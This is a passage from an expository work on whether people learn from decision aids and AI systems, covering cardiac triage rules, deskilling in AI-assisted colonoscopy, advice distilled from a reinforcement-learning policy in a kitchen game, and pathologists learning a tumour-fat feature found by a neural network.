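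To separate the two possibilities, researchers need to compare doctors who have seen the formula with doctors who never have, preferably at other hospitals, and they need records of how both groups made decisions beforehand. Green had the earlier records but no comparison group. The weeks without cards in his study came close to testing how doctors decide unaided, though he had not planned them as a test.

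### Other reasons why admissions might have fallen

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.069 to 0.398, and even a ratio of 0.398 would lower the invented hospital's 80% to 61%. The result for the cards is much less certain, with an interval from 0.36 to 3.0. The admission rate was 53% in weeks without cards, and the cards could have moved it to anywhere from about 29% to 77%.

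The timing is a bigger problem, because Green and Mehr had no data between October 1985 and December 1987. The fall could have happened at any point in those 27 months, and the talk came near the end of them. Many of the residents were also new by then. Doctors across the country were discussing unnecessary CCU admissions, and the newer residents may have arrived with different habits.

Green and Mehr reply that neither the hospital nor the department changed its policy. The hospital went on encouraging doctors to put every patient with chest pain in the CCU. Its private physicians kept sending patients there at about the old rate. They are the closest thing the study has to a control group, and their steady rate counts against any explanation that would affect the whole hospital. It is weaker evidence against a change among doctors training at a university.

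The talk also showed the department that most of its CCU patients had not had heart attacks, and colleagues afterwards often questioned low-risk admissions at departmental conferences. Residents might have already known which patients they could safely keep out of the CCU, and cut admissions to avoid criticism. *The power of simplicity*, an article on simple decision rules, attributes the original 90% to fear of lawsuits. If that was the reason, the talk may have made residents feel safer about acting on what they already knew. The interviews cannot settle this because they took place after a year with the cards, and remembering the list does not prove that residents used it to make decisions.

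The residents' decisions varied with the patient's sex as well as the seven findings. In *Differences in Management of Suspected Myocardial Infarction in Men and Women*, Green and Ruffin (1993) studied the same hospital in the trial year and found that a woman's odds of going to the CCU were about a third of those of a man of the same age and calculated risk (odds ratio 0.362). Women were about as likely as men to have had a heart attack, and the formula does not use the patient's sex.

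Some of the fall was probably due to learning, since the residents put most of the patients who had heart attacks in the CCU and sent many of the others elsewhere. It is much less clear that a single talk would have the same effect at another hospital. Hagen thinks the talk worked because the audience was small and the residents got informal feedback for months. He contrasts this with lectures to large, unprepared audiences, which seldom change what doctors do.

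### Three questions instead of seven findings

The second of Green and Mehr's crude rules became well known as a decision tree:

1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment? If so, send the patient to the CCU.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of the other findings? If so, choose the CCU, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

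*The power of simplicity* says that the Michigan researchers had doctors use this tree instead of the formula, which doctors disliked because they didn't understand it. But Green and Mehr's paper reports only how well the tree would have done on past patients, and does not describe doctors using it.

The tree is easy to remember, but it sometimes ranks patients differently from the formula. Suppose a man's main complaint is chest pain, he takes nitroglycerin and his ECG is normal. His chance of ischemia is 27% according to the card, and the tree sends him to the CCU. Another man has had a heart attack, takes nitroglycerin and has an abnormal T wave, but his chest pain is not his main complaint. His chance is 47%, and the tree sends him to an ordinary bed. Such patients may be too rare to spoil the tree's average performance, but a doctor who uses it should still know about them.

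Doctors at Cook County Hospital, a large public hospital in Chicago, did use a short rule in practice. This one predicts major heart complications within 72 hours, using the ECG and three other clinical signs, and sorts patients into four risk groups. Reilly and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of a Clinical Decision Rule on Hospital Triage of Patients*, compared 207 patients from March 1997 with 1,008 from late 1999, when the rule had become standard after three months of testing and training. Their main measure was

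efficiency = patients without complications sent to an observation unit or unmonitored ward ÷ all patients without complications

Efficiency rose from 21% to 36%, entirely because doctors sent fewer very-low-risk patients to cardiac beds. About 0.8% of very-low-risk patients had a major complication, according to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2019). Among patients who had complications, the share in a cardiac bed rose from 89% to 94%, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from an 11-point fall to a 39-point rise.

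This study also had no comparison hospital without the rule, and much else could have changed in more than two years. In 1999 efficiency was 38% when doctors used the rule and 27% when they didn't. The 27% is slightly above the 21% of 1997, so doctors may have learned something from the training even when they ignored the rule, although they may also have ignored it for particular kinds of patient. Unlike in Michigan, most of the improvement seems to have depended on using the rule.

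### Endoscopists who found less without the AI

Practising with a tool can also make people worse at working without it. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, done partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Specialists judge endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system then switched on or off automatically, depending on the date.

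Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

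On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only these days with the days without it would show a gain of 2.9 points, even though the same doctors had found adenomas more often before they had any AI. In Michigan, doctors may have learned from the formula and done better in the weeks without cards, which would make a useful formula look useless. The Polish comparison may have the opposite bias, because a loss of skill or attention could have made doctors find fewer adenomas on days without AI and so made the system look more useful than it was. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have inflated the benefits reported in earlier randomised trials.

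The evidence of a loss is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may examine the bowel faster and miss more, and nobody had recorded how long they took. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, though the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to letters about the study, described the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

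In one of those letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may focus more on other parts of the job, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no loss of skill. It covered 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre, which had AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out that the research team included developers of the system. The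 study had no group of endoscopists who never used AI, so the stronger ones might have improved without it.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients in rooms with and without AI could also explain the result.

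### Why the two groups might have gone in opposite directions

A doctor can remember seven findings. The colonoscopy system marks a spot on the screen but gives no rule, so to learn from it she would have to work out what the marked spots have in common. The better Japanese endoscopists may have done this.

The Michigan residents also had to make the whole decision themselves, even in weeks with the cards. An endoscopist using the AI can leave part of the search to the computer. In an earlier experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had such a system. Searching a moving picture takes steady attention, which can slacken even if doctors still know what an adenoma looks like. If that happened in Poland, a few weeks without the AI might restore their attention, but the study did not include a period when the centres had given up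 the system altogether.

The two groups also differed in how much they had to gain. Residents who sent nine in ten patients to the CCU could improve a lot just by learning which patients did not need it, and colleagues kept discussing their admissions for months. The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice, so they had less to learn from the AI and more skill to lose.

Neither study can show which of these differences matters. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the AI. Researchers would repeat the Michigan mistake if they treated all the unaided periods in such a trial as equivalent. They would need long periods, and would have to compare the unaided work of doctors who had just used the AI with that of doctors who had not yet seen it.

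## A kitchen management game: tips extracted from an optimal policy

The Michigan residents seem to have learned from a formula designed only to predict ischemia. An analyst who wants people to learn could instead record what they do now and look for the one piece of advice that would improve their performance most. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) developed a way to do this and tested it on more than 2,000 players of a computer game. *Management Science* printed their paper, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, in January 2026.

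### The game

The player runs a kitchen that has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger a worker must chop the meat, then cook it, then plate it. The three virtual workers take different numbers of steps over each task:

| | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players do not see these numbers. They find out how long a worker takes to do a task by assigning it. When the only task available for a free worker is one he does badly, the player must either assign it or leave him idle until a better one comes up.

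With all three workers, the best possible time is 20 steps, and the server should never cook. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the best possible time becomes 34 steps. The server now has to cook, because the sous-chef would need 32 steps just to cook all four burgers. In the best solution, the server and sous-chef cook two burgers each. This takes the server 24 steps but the sous-chef only 16, which leaves the sous-chef time to chop the meat for three of the four burgers.

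Every assignment in the kitchen affects what the player can do later, whereas a judge who sets bail can consider one defendant at a time. A player who finishes in 38 steps knows at most that four were wasted, and can't easily tell which of the twelve assignments wasted them.

### How the researchers chose a tip

The method has five steps:

1. Record people playing without advice. The researchers recorded 183 people with full staff and 172 in the version where the chef leaves.
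2. Train a program to play as well as possible by reinforcement learning, in which it plays many games and adjusts towards the choices that led to better results. The product is a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation.
3. Estimate *Q\**(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing perfectly from then on. Each time step costs one point, so *Q\** is minus the number of steps still needed.
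4. List the possible tips. Each has the form "if the situation meets condition ψ, take action *a*".
5. Go through the recorded games with each tip, put its action in place of the player's wherever its condition holds, and add up the values. The tip with the highest total wins.

In symbols, the chosen tip is the ρ that maximises

(1 ÷ *k*) × Σᵢ Σₜ *Q\**(*s*ᵢₜ, *a*ᵢₜ ⊕ ρ)

Here *k* is the number of recorded games, *s*ᵢₜ is the situation at step *t* of game *i*, and *a*ᵢₜ is what the player did there. The expression *a*ᵢₜ ⊕ ρ stands for the tip's action where the tip applies and the player's own action everywhere else. The best tip is the one that would have most raised the value of players' recorded decisions if they had followed it and changed nothing else.

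Suppose a player gives the sous-chef a burger to cook, and perfect play from there would take another 25 steps. Giving it to the server would have left only 23. A tip that corrects this decision earns two points, one for each step saved. Correcting decisions that add no steps earns nothing, even if the tip corrects five of them in every game. Unlike rule lists that summarise a whole model, such a tip covers only a case where people's choices differ from the model's and take more steps.

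The calculation rests on an assumption. A player who follows a tip will meet different situations later in the game, and the researchers had no recordings of people who had seen the tips. They therefore assumed that a tip changes little about which situations arise:

*D*(π_H ⊕ ρ) ≈ *D*(π_H)

where π_H is the way people play and *D* is how often each situation occurs. They report that the situations did not shift much in practice. But they also explain the failure of a rival tip by saying that it led players into unfamiliar situations, which they then handled badly. *Q\** has a related weakness, because it gives the value of an action for somebody who plays perfectly afterwards, and the people who need tips don't.

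The resulting rules were still too complicated for players because each covered one task, one worker and one particular burger. The researchers merged rules that shared a task and a worker, so two rules about the server cooking became "Server should cook twice". They dropped tips that applied in fewer than 10% of recorded situations or contradicted the trained program more than half the time. They gave people only one tip because players in pilot studies could not use several at once.

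### What the tips did

New players then took part in a randomised experiment, 1,317 with full staff and 1,011 in the version where the chef leaves. One group got no tip, a second got the algorithm's tip, and a third got the tip earlier players had recommended most often. The fourth got a frequency-based tip, which named an action on which players and the optimal policy often differed, whether or not the difference mattered.

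With full staff, the algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate". In the third and last round, 35% of the people who saw it played a perfect game, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. These shares differed much more between groups after the chef left. The averages below come from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

| Advice after the chef left | Average steps, first round | Average steps, fourth round | Perfect games, fourth round |
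|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 37.8 | under 1% |
| "Server should cook twice" (algorithm) | 38.2 | 37.1 | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" (earlier players) | 38.3 | 37.6 | under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" (frequency) | 38.7 | 38.4 | under 1% |

The last column makes the algorithm's tip look more powerful than the averages do. In the fourth round, the tip saved 0.7 steps out of about 38, or just under 2%. A perfect game also requires the server to cook twice, so anyone who obeyed "cook once" could not play one. Lee and Sinchaisri note in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that such a player could still finish in 35 steps. The comparison with the group that got no advice is fairer because those players were free to try anything. After four rounds, almost none of them had found the best solution.

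Bastani and colleagues write that players without a tip needed four rounds to do as well as the tip group did in its first. Judging by their averages, three rounds seem to have been enough, since players without a tip averaged 38.17 steps in the third round and the tip group averaged 38.19 in its first.

The analysis also left out nearly half of the 1,965 people who started the harder version. The remaining 1,011 finished and met the conditions for inclusion, such as passing an attention check. Dropping people after assigning them to groups can distort a comparison, for instance if a confusing tip makes weaker players give up. But 247 of the 1,011, close to a quarter, had received the algorithm's tip, so there is no sign that the tip drove away many more people than the other conditions did.

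The frequency-based tip was correct, since the sous-chef does plate twice in the best solution, but people who saw it did worse than people who saw no tip. Plating comes late in the game, when little time can still be saved, and the tip doesn't address the cooking that delays everything else. An analyst who picks true statements from a good model without asking what difference they make could do harm in the same way.

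### Right advice that looked wrong

The tip "Server should cook twice" contradicts what players had just learned. They had spent two rounds in a full kitchen where the server should never cook, and he is still the slowest cook.

The earlier players struggled to see past this. After four rounds without the chef, they chose the tip they thought would most help future players from a list that included the correct one. The most popular choice, with 28% of the votes, was "Server should cook once", and 24% chose "Server should never cook". The best performers also preferred "cook once", which was closer to the correct tip than "never cook", but the server needed to cook more than once.

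New players accepted this wrong advice far more readily than the right advice. According to Lee and Sinchaisri, between 83% and 88% of players followed "cook once", depending on the round. The share who followed "cook twice" rose from 24% to 48% over the four rounds, as people gained experience of the smaller kitchen.

Players who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often as players who saw the tip to do so, so the agreement fraction is misleading here and the gap is weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems. The gap also puts the analyst in an awkward position, because practitioners will tend to accept a tip that matches what they already do but learn little from it. A tip that could teach them something will often look like a mistake, as some of the crime predictions did to the Dutch intelligence officers.

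Knowing that the advice came from a machine does not seem to have been the obstacle. The main experiment did not reveal the source of any tip. In a pilot study that 90 people completed, telling players that an AI had chosen the tip made no significant difference to how many followed it, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

Bastani and colleagues then tried to raise compliance in a further experiment with 1,496 players. In the first two rounds without the chef, one group earned the maximum bonus if they had the server cook twice. A second group read that most of the best players had adopted the tip even though it might seem counter-intuitive. A third got both the payment and the message, and a fourth saw "cook once" for one round before seeing "cook twice". The payment alone raised compliance in the last round by 18%, although it had stopped two rounds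 earlier. Payment and message together raised it by 13%, and the message alone by 8%. Showing "cook once" first made no meaningful difference.

Performance hardly improved. The paid group finished 0.4 steps faster than players who had only the tip, and the group with both payment and message was no faster. The researchers conclude that people gain little from following the tip if they don't understand how to fit it into the rest of their game. The paid group's small gain is weaker evidence for this than the other group's lack of one. The researchers had predicted that the tip would save an average player 1.8 steps, so if payment persuaded 18 more players in every hundred to follow it, the average should have improved by only about 0.3 steps.

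### Did players learn more than the tip told them?

Bastani and colleagues looked for signs that players had worked out parts of the best solution they had not been told. In that solution, the sous-chef plates twice and the server chops once. Players who saw the algorithm's tip did both increasingly often, but players who got no advice or saw "cook once" did not. Those who saw the frequency-based tip followed it to some extent but did not discover the rest of the solution.

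This is good evidence that one well-chosen tip can lead people to a better overall strategy. It is harder to judge how much of the change is learning. A server who cooks for 24 steps has little time to chop, so a player who follows the tip will probably give most of the chopping to the sous-chef without any new insight. The players' comments suggest that some did think the tip through, after first ignoring it or trying it without success.

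The tip also stayed on the screen in every round to which it applied, so players were never tested on it unaided. All four rounds had the same burgers, workers and speeds, so a player could have reached 34 steps by remembering a sequence that worked. A fifth round without the tip would have shown whether people remembered it. To test whether they understood it, the game could have included a server who needs 20 steps to cook, since cooking twice would then take him 40 steps. Like MYCIN's rules, the tip came without an explanation that could have helped players recognize when it no longer held.

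### Why players did not use the tip

Lee and Sinchaisri read what the 247 players who received the tip "cook twice" wrote about it afterwards. Some treated it as a rule and planned everything else around it. Others took it as a hint to use the server more, or as something to test. Many ignored it at first. One of these players had the server cook once in each of the first two rounds and took 38 steps both times, then tried the tip and finished two rounds in 34 steps each.

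Another player followed the tip immediately, took 41 steps, then went back to having the server cook once and needed 38 in each remaining round. Giving up the tip was sensible given what that player had seen. The best way of cooking once takes only one more step than the best way of cooking twice, so a clumsy attempt at cooking twice can easily take more steps than cooking once.

Some players found the tip counter-intuitive, hard to carry out or disappointing in its results. A few were unsure what it meant ("Does chopping count as cooking?"), lost count of what the server had cooked, or worried about their bonus while they experimented. When Lee and Sinchaisri asked 60 new players about these six barriers, 65% said the tip seemed counter-intuitive, 57% blamed it for bad results, and 47% found it hard to carry out. From the second round onwards, players who reported any of these three problems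 were less likely to say they intended to follow the tip. About half of those who had disliked it from the start still agreed that it had shown them ideas they would otherwise have missed.

Intending to follow the tip was also only weakly correlated with following it, at about 0.3 in the last two rounds and not significantly before that. Results varied widely even among players who had the server cook twice. Players who said they preferred structure and rules were somewhat more likely to comply straight away, but this may be due to chance, given 60 players and dozens of correlations.

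Lee and Sinchaisri ask in what sense such a tip is optimal if people do worse while learning to use it. "Cook once" might be better advice for someone who will play only one more round. An analyst could account for this by replacing *Q\** with the value of each action given how people really play afterwards, but that would require recordings of enough players who had tried the unfamiliar action.

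### Writing the advice as instructions

Part of the difficulty may be that the tip gives a number but not the order of the tasks. In the best solution, the server chops once and then cooks twice in a row, which players have to discover for themselves. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen have worked on advice that specifies the order.

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues also begin with a computed strategy, but theirs is for planning. It determines which facts to look up, and when to stop looking and decide. In their earlier work, *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), a program turned the strategy into a flowchart. People largely understood the flowcharts and made better decisions with them than after conventional training. But people can only use such a flowchart to check a step they have already thought of. *Boosting human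 decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) compared this kind of flowchart with plain instructions for what to do first, what to do next and when to stop.

Forty-two people clicked on coloured points on a screen, half of them guided by a flowchart and half by two sentences describing the same strategy. The share of clicks that agreed with the strategy was 68.8% with the flowchart and 85.2% with the sentences. Each round took 31.6 seconds with the flowchart and 21.0 with the sentences. To measure only how clear the advice was, the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers under the points meant or that there was a decision to make. They wrote these sentences by hand, but later built an algorithm that turns flowcharts into instructions. In a second experiment, the algorithm's instructions helped people plan a cheaper road trip and choose a better mortgage.

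Instructions like these might have helped the players who could not fit "cook twice" into their game. But those players might also have learned less, because complete instructions would have left them nothing to work out. Complete instructions for the kitchen would also be long, and pilot players struggled with even a few tips together.

Becker and colleagues' instructions, like the kitchen tips, stay in view while people decide. Some of the same researchers have also tried to teach people to plan well without help. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a tutor that responds to each step of a person's planning. As Becker and colleagues describe it, the tutor praises good steps and imposes a wait after poor ones, the length of which depends on how poor the step was. People trained this way also planned better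 in a different and more complex task. This is closer to an unaided test than anything in the kitchen study, though the tasks were still puzzles on a screen.

### From the kitchen to a hospital

Bastani and colleagues chose their game partly because they could compute the best way to play it. They knew that no one could do better than 34 steps, and their program could play as many practice games as it needed. No hospital has a simulator that can show what would have happened to a patient if a doctor had ordered the tests in a different sequence.

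For such cases they suggest learning from the records of the best workers instead. Those tips could spread good practice, but they would be unlikely to go far beyond what somebody already does, and in the kitchen game even the best players had missed the best solution. Records of real work also leave things out, a problem the bail researchers faced too. If the best doctors get good results partly because they see easier patients, or act on something that nobody writes down, an algorithm may attribute those results to the wrong habit.

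The general idea has a counterpart in medicine. Bastani and colleagues cite research showing that experienced emergency doctors order laboratory tests early in a visit, which shortens the patient's stay. The rule is simple, but a doctor may take years to discover it because many other things affect how long a patient waits. Less experienced doctors learned it from faster colleagues. Advice about the timing of routine work seems the most promising use for the method, since hospitals already log the order of events and the result is easy to measure.

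The finding about compliance probably applies to real work better than the algorithm does, and compliance may be even harder to get there. The game involves no luck, so a player who used the tip well saw the benefit at once. A doctor who follows good advice may still lose the patient, and may then drop the advice even though it was good. She may also have held her belief for twenty years, while the players had held theirs about the server for two rounds. A player risked a bonus of at most 75 cents by testing the tip, but a doctor cannot experiment on patients so freely. An analyst with a counter-intuitive tip would therefore first need to give the doctor past or simulated cases on which she can practise using it and make mistakes.

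## Colon cancer and chess: teaching experts what a neural network found

The best tip in the kitchen game was a four-word sentence, but many of the patterns a neural network learns aren't in words, because the network stores them as long lists of numbers. An analyst can still collect cases in which a pattern is present, show them to experts, and see whether the experts learn to recognise it. Researchers have tried this with pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, and with chess grandmasters.

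### Predicting survival from tissue slides

After a surgeon removes a bowel cancer, a pathologist studies thin stained slices of it. In stage II the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, and in stage III it has. Chemotherapy after surgery helps a small share of stage II patients and can seriously harm the others, so doctors want to know which patients are at high risk.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, built a system to predict survival using slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria. One network located the tumour on each slide. A second was trained on small square images of the tumour and how long each patient had survived, and learned to produce a risk score. The researchers did not specify which tissue features the second network should use.

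The researchers then tested the system on two groups of 1,239 and 738 patients. For predicting death from the cancer within five years, the area under the curve was 0.70 in one group and 0.69 in the other. Nine facts that hospitals already record, such as the patient's age and how deep the tumour had grown, did about as well on their own (0.68 in both groups). Combining them with the network's score gave 0.73 and 0.72. The network alone was therefore only slightly better than the nine facts, but it seemed to be using information that they left out.

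To check, Wulczyn and colleagues tried to predict the network's scores from the nine facts with a regression, and calculated

R² = 1 − (variance of the regression's errors ÷ variance of the network's scores)

An R² of 1 would mean that the known facts reproduce the scores perfectly, and an R² of 0 that they don't help at all. R² was 0.18 in both groups, so the known facts explained 18% of the variation in the scores, and the other 82% came from something else in the pictures.

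### Two hundred clusters and one name

To find out what that was, the researchers sorted the pictures by appearance:

1. They cut the tumour areas into square patches about half a millimetre across.
2. They ran the patches through a different network, which other researchers had trained on everyday photographs to tell similar pictures from dissimilar ones. It turned each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that patches that look alike get similar lists.
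3. They grouped 100,000 patches with an algorithm called *k*-means. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats this until the groups settle. After trying between 10 and 500 groups, the researchers chose 200.
4. For each patient, they calculated what percentage of the tumour patches fell into each group, or cluster.
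5. They used these percentages in a regression to predict the survival network's score, and picked out the ten clusters that together predicted it best.
6. They showed pathologists the patches closest to the centre of each of the ten, and asked them to describe what they saw.

The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in the scores in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Comparing these figures with 18% overstates the clusters' advantage, because 200 variables can fit more than nine can. The ten best clusters alone explained 57% and 61%, which is a fairer comparison. All these percentages measure fidelity to the network's scores, not how well the clusters predict survival.

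The pathologists' descriptions also exposed a possible fault. One of the ten clusters consisted of out-of-focus areas, mostly of less aggressive tumour, and in the first group of patients it was associated with lower risk scores. The blur itself cannot lower a patient's risk. A pathologist who sees these patches can discard the cluster, but could not have detected the problem from a risk score alone.

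Another cluster had by far the highest average risk score, at 2.76, while the next highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches showing cancer inside small vessels, a danger sign pathologists already knew, averaged 1.03. The high-risk cluster's patches showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, which the researchers named the "tumor adipose feature", or TAF. The share of a patient's tumour that belonged to this cluster predicted death from the cancer almost as well as the whole network did, with an area under the curve of 0.66 compared with the network's 0.68.

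Wulczyn and colleagues found that TAF predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category. This matters because tumours that have grown deep into the bowel wall are more likely to reach fat, so TAF might have predicted survival only as a sign of depth, which pathologists already record.

### How pathologists learned the feature

Wulczyn and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise TAF in single patches. Five people studied the 25 examples closest to the cluster's centre and 25 more chosen from the cluster at random. They practised on 50 more patches and then saw the right answers. In the final test they judged 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster. The two pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the three non-pathologists got between 90.0% and 95.5%.

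Recognising the pattern seems to depend more on visual skill than on medical training. But all five people tested were among the paper's authors, and the test measured only whether they agreed with the clustering algorithm, not whether a pathologist looking at whole slides would learn anything about a patient's prognosis.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in this field, discussed the published example patches and looked at four more examples at different magnifications. They then reviewed some archived cases together until they agreed on what counted as TAF. Each then examined all 258 patients' slides separately, using an ordinary microscope with no help from a computer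 and without knowing who had survived. They graded TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

They chose the same one of the four grades in 72% of cases, and agreed in 90% on whether TAF was widespread. Because two people can also agree by luck, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

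For widespread TAF, kappa was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 68% of cases. That kappa is good for a feature the two had only just learned. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for a sign pathologists have used for many years, invasion of small vessels on ordinary slides.

The pathologists settled their disagreements together, and the researchers compared the final grades with survival. A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the other at any given time. These ratios compare patients with those who had no TAF, after adjustment for the cancer's stage:

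| Extent of TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio for death from any cause | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (40%), compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). The higher risk remained after further adjustment for age, tumour grade and several other known factors.

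The results in the table look more like a threshold than the quantity-dependent association L'Imperio and colleagues describe. Patients with TAF in one or several places did no worse than patients without it, though these two groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The preplanned main analysis combined "several places" with "widespread" and found a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause. The hazard ratio for death from the cancer itself was 1.86, with an interval from 0.95 to 3.62, so it could be due to chance. Only 36 patients in the study were recorded as having died of the cancer.

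Wulczyn and Liu (2023), two of the researchers at Google, describe this in *Learning from deep learning* as the first demonstration, to their knowledge, of medical experts learning a new prognostic feature from machine learning. It comes close to an unaided test, since the network played no part once the pathologists had studied the examples. The researchers also compared the pathologists' grades with what happened to patients, which is better evidence than agreement with the network because it could have shown that the network was wrong about TAF. But both pathologists co-authored the study, and they worked at the same hospital. The hazard ratios are also based on grades that the two had agreed on, and one pathologist working alone would probably do slightly worse.

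### A similar feature that people had found by eye

While Google's researchers were analysing clusters, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, noticed a very similar feature through a microscope. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas, and published it in 2021, the same year as TAF. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland, or one group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

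In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024), Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues checked how many of the published TAF patches met this definition. The team included people who had worked on each of the two features.

| Patches | Share that met the SARIFA definition |
|---|---|
| TAF, closest to the cluster's centre | 25 of 25 |
| All TAF patches | 117 of 175 |
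| Patches from outside the TAF cluster | 0 of 125 |

In most of the 58 TAF patches that failed, the tumour was near fat but separated from it by other tissue or by inflammation. In some, only mucus touched the fat. A few contained no tumour cells beside the fat, only inflamed tissue or nerve cells that looked like cancer.

The overlap makes both features more believable, because two groups working with different patients and methods would be unlikely to arrive at almost the same pattern if it were a quirk of one network or one hospital's slides. It also weakens the idea that the network had seen something people could not. Pathologists had long seen tumours beside fat under the microscope, and the Augsburg group recognised that this mattered without using a network.

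TAF requires only that tumour and fat be close together, while SARIFA requires contact, so researchers can test whether closeness alone matters by studying tumours that have TAF but not SARIFA. Among 138 SARIFA-negative tumours in a public database, Reitsam and colleagues found TAF in 45. Overall survival tended to be shorter for these 45 patients than for the other 93, but not significantly (p = 0.22). This suggests that contact is what matters, though the sample was small and closeness could still have some effect. Reitsam and colleagues also found closeness harder to judge than contact, because nobody has defined how close the tumour and fat must be.

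Another difference is the amount needed. One spot makes a tumour SARIFA-positive, yet in Monza the patients with TAF in one place did no worse than patients with none. Perhaps many of those single spots were close to fat without touching it. Reitsam and colleagues also mention that most SARIFA-positive tumours show contact on most of their slides, so few patients may have a single point of contact, and those patients may not be at high risk either.

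Nobody yet knows why contact with fat should be dangerous. One hypothesis is that fat cells feed the tumour. Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours with TAF. But they measured gene activity in whole pieces of tissue, and a piece with more fat cells would show more activity in these genes even if the cancer cells were no different. Like many of MYCIN's rules, the feature still lacks what Clancey called support.

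### What has happened since 2024

The version found by eye has been tested further than the one found by the network. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined the published studies of SARIFA in bowel cancer. Across seven groups with 5,932 patients, those with SARIFA-positive tumours died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01), after adjustment for other known risks. The results varied little between groups. Pathologists also agree well on whether a tumour is SARIFA-positive. In *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (2025), a study of 1,876 patients, eight investigators had an average kappa of 0.80.

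All of these studies looked back at old records, and several of the researchers who conducted or combined them had helped develop SARIFA. The 2026 analysis still calls for studies that follow new patients. It also cites one study in which chemotherapy after surgery seemed to help SARIFA-positive patients more than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. A doctor who knows that a patient is at high risk also needs to know whether treatment will change that risk.

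Evidence on TAF has grown more slowly. Reitsam and colleagues reported worse survival with TAF among 196 patients in the public database, but they had counted every SARIFA-positive tumour as having TAF, so this is not a clean replication. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) recorded both features to compare them with the scores of other networks. In 2024 Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue feature first found by deep learning that pathologists used in routine work. TAF may never become the first, because a pathologist who wants to use the idea can now choose SARIFA, which is more sharply defined and has much more evidence behind it.

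### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

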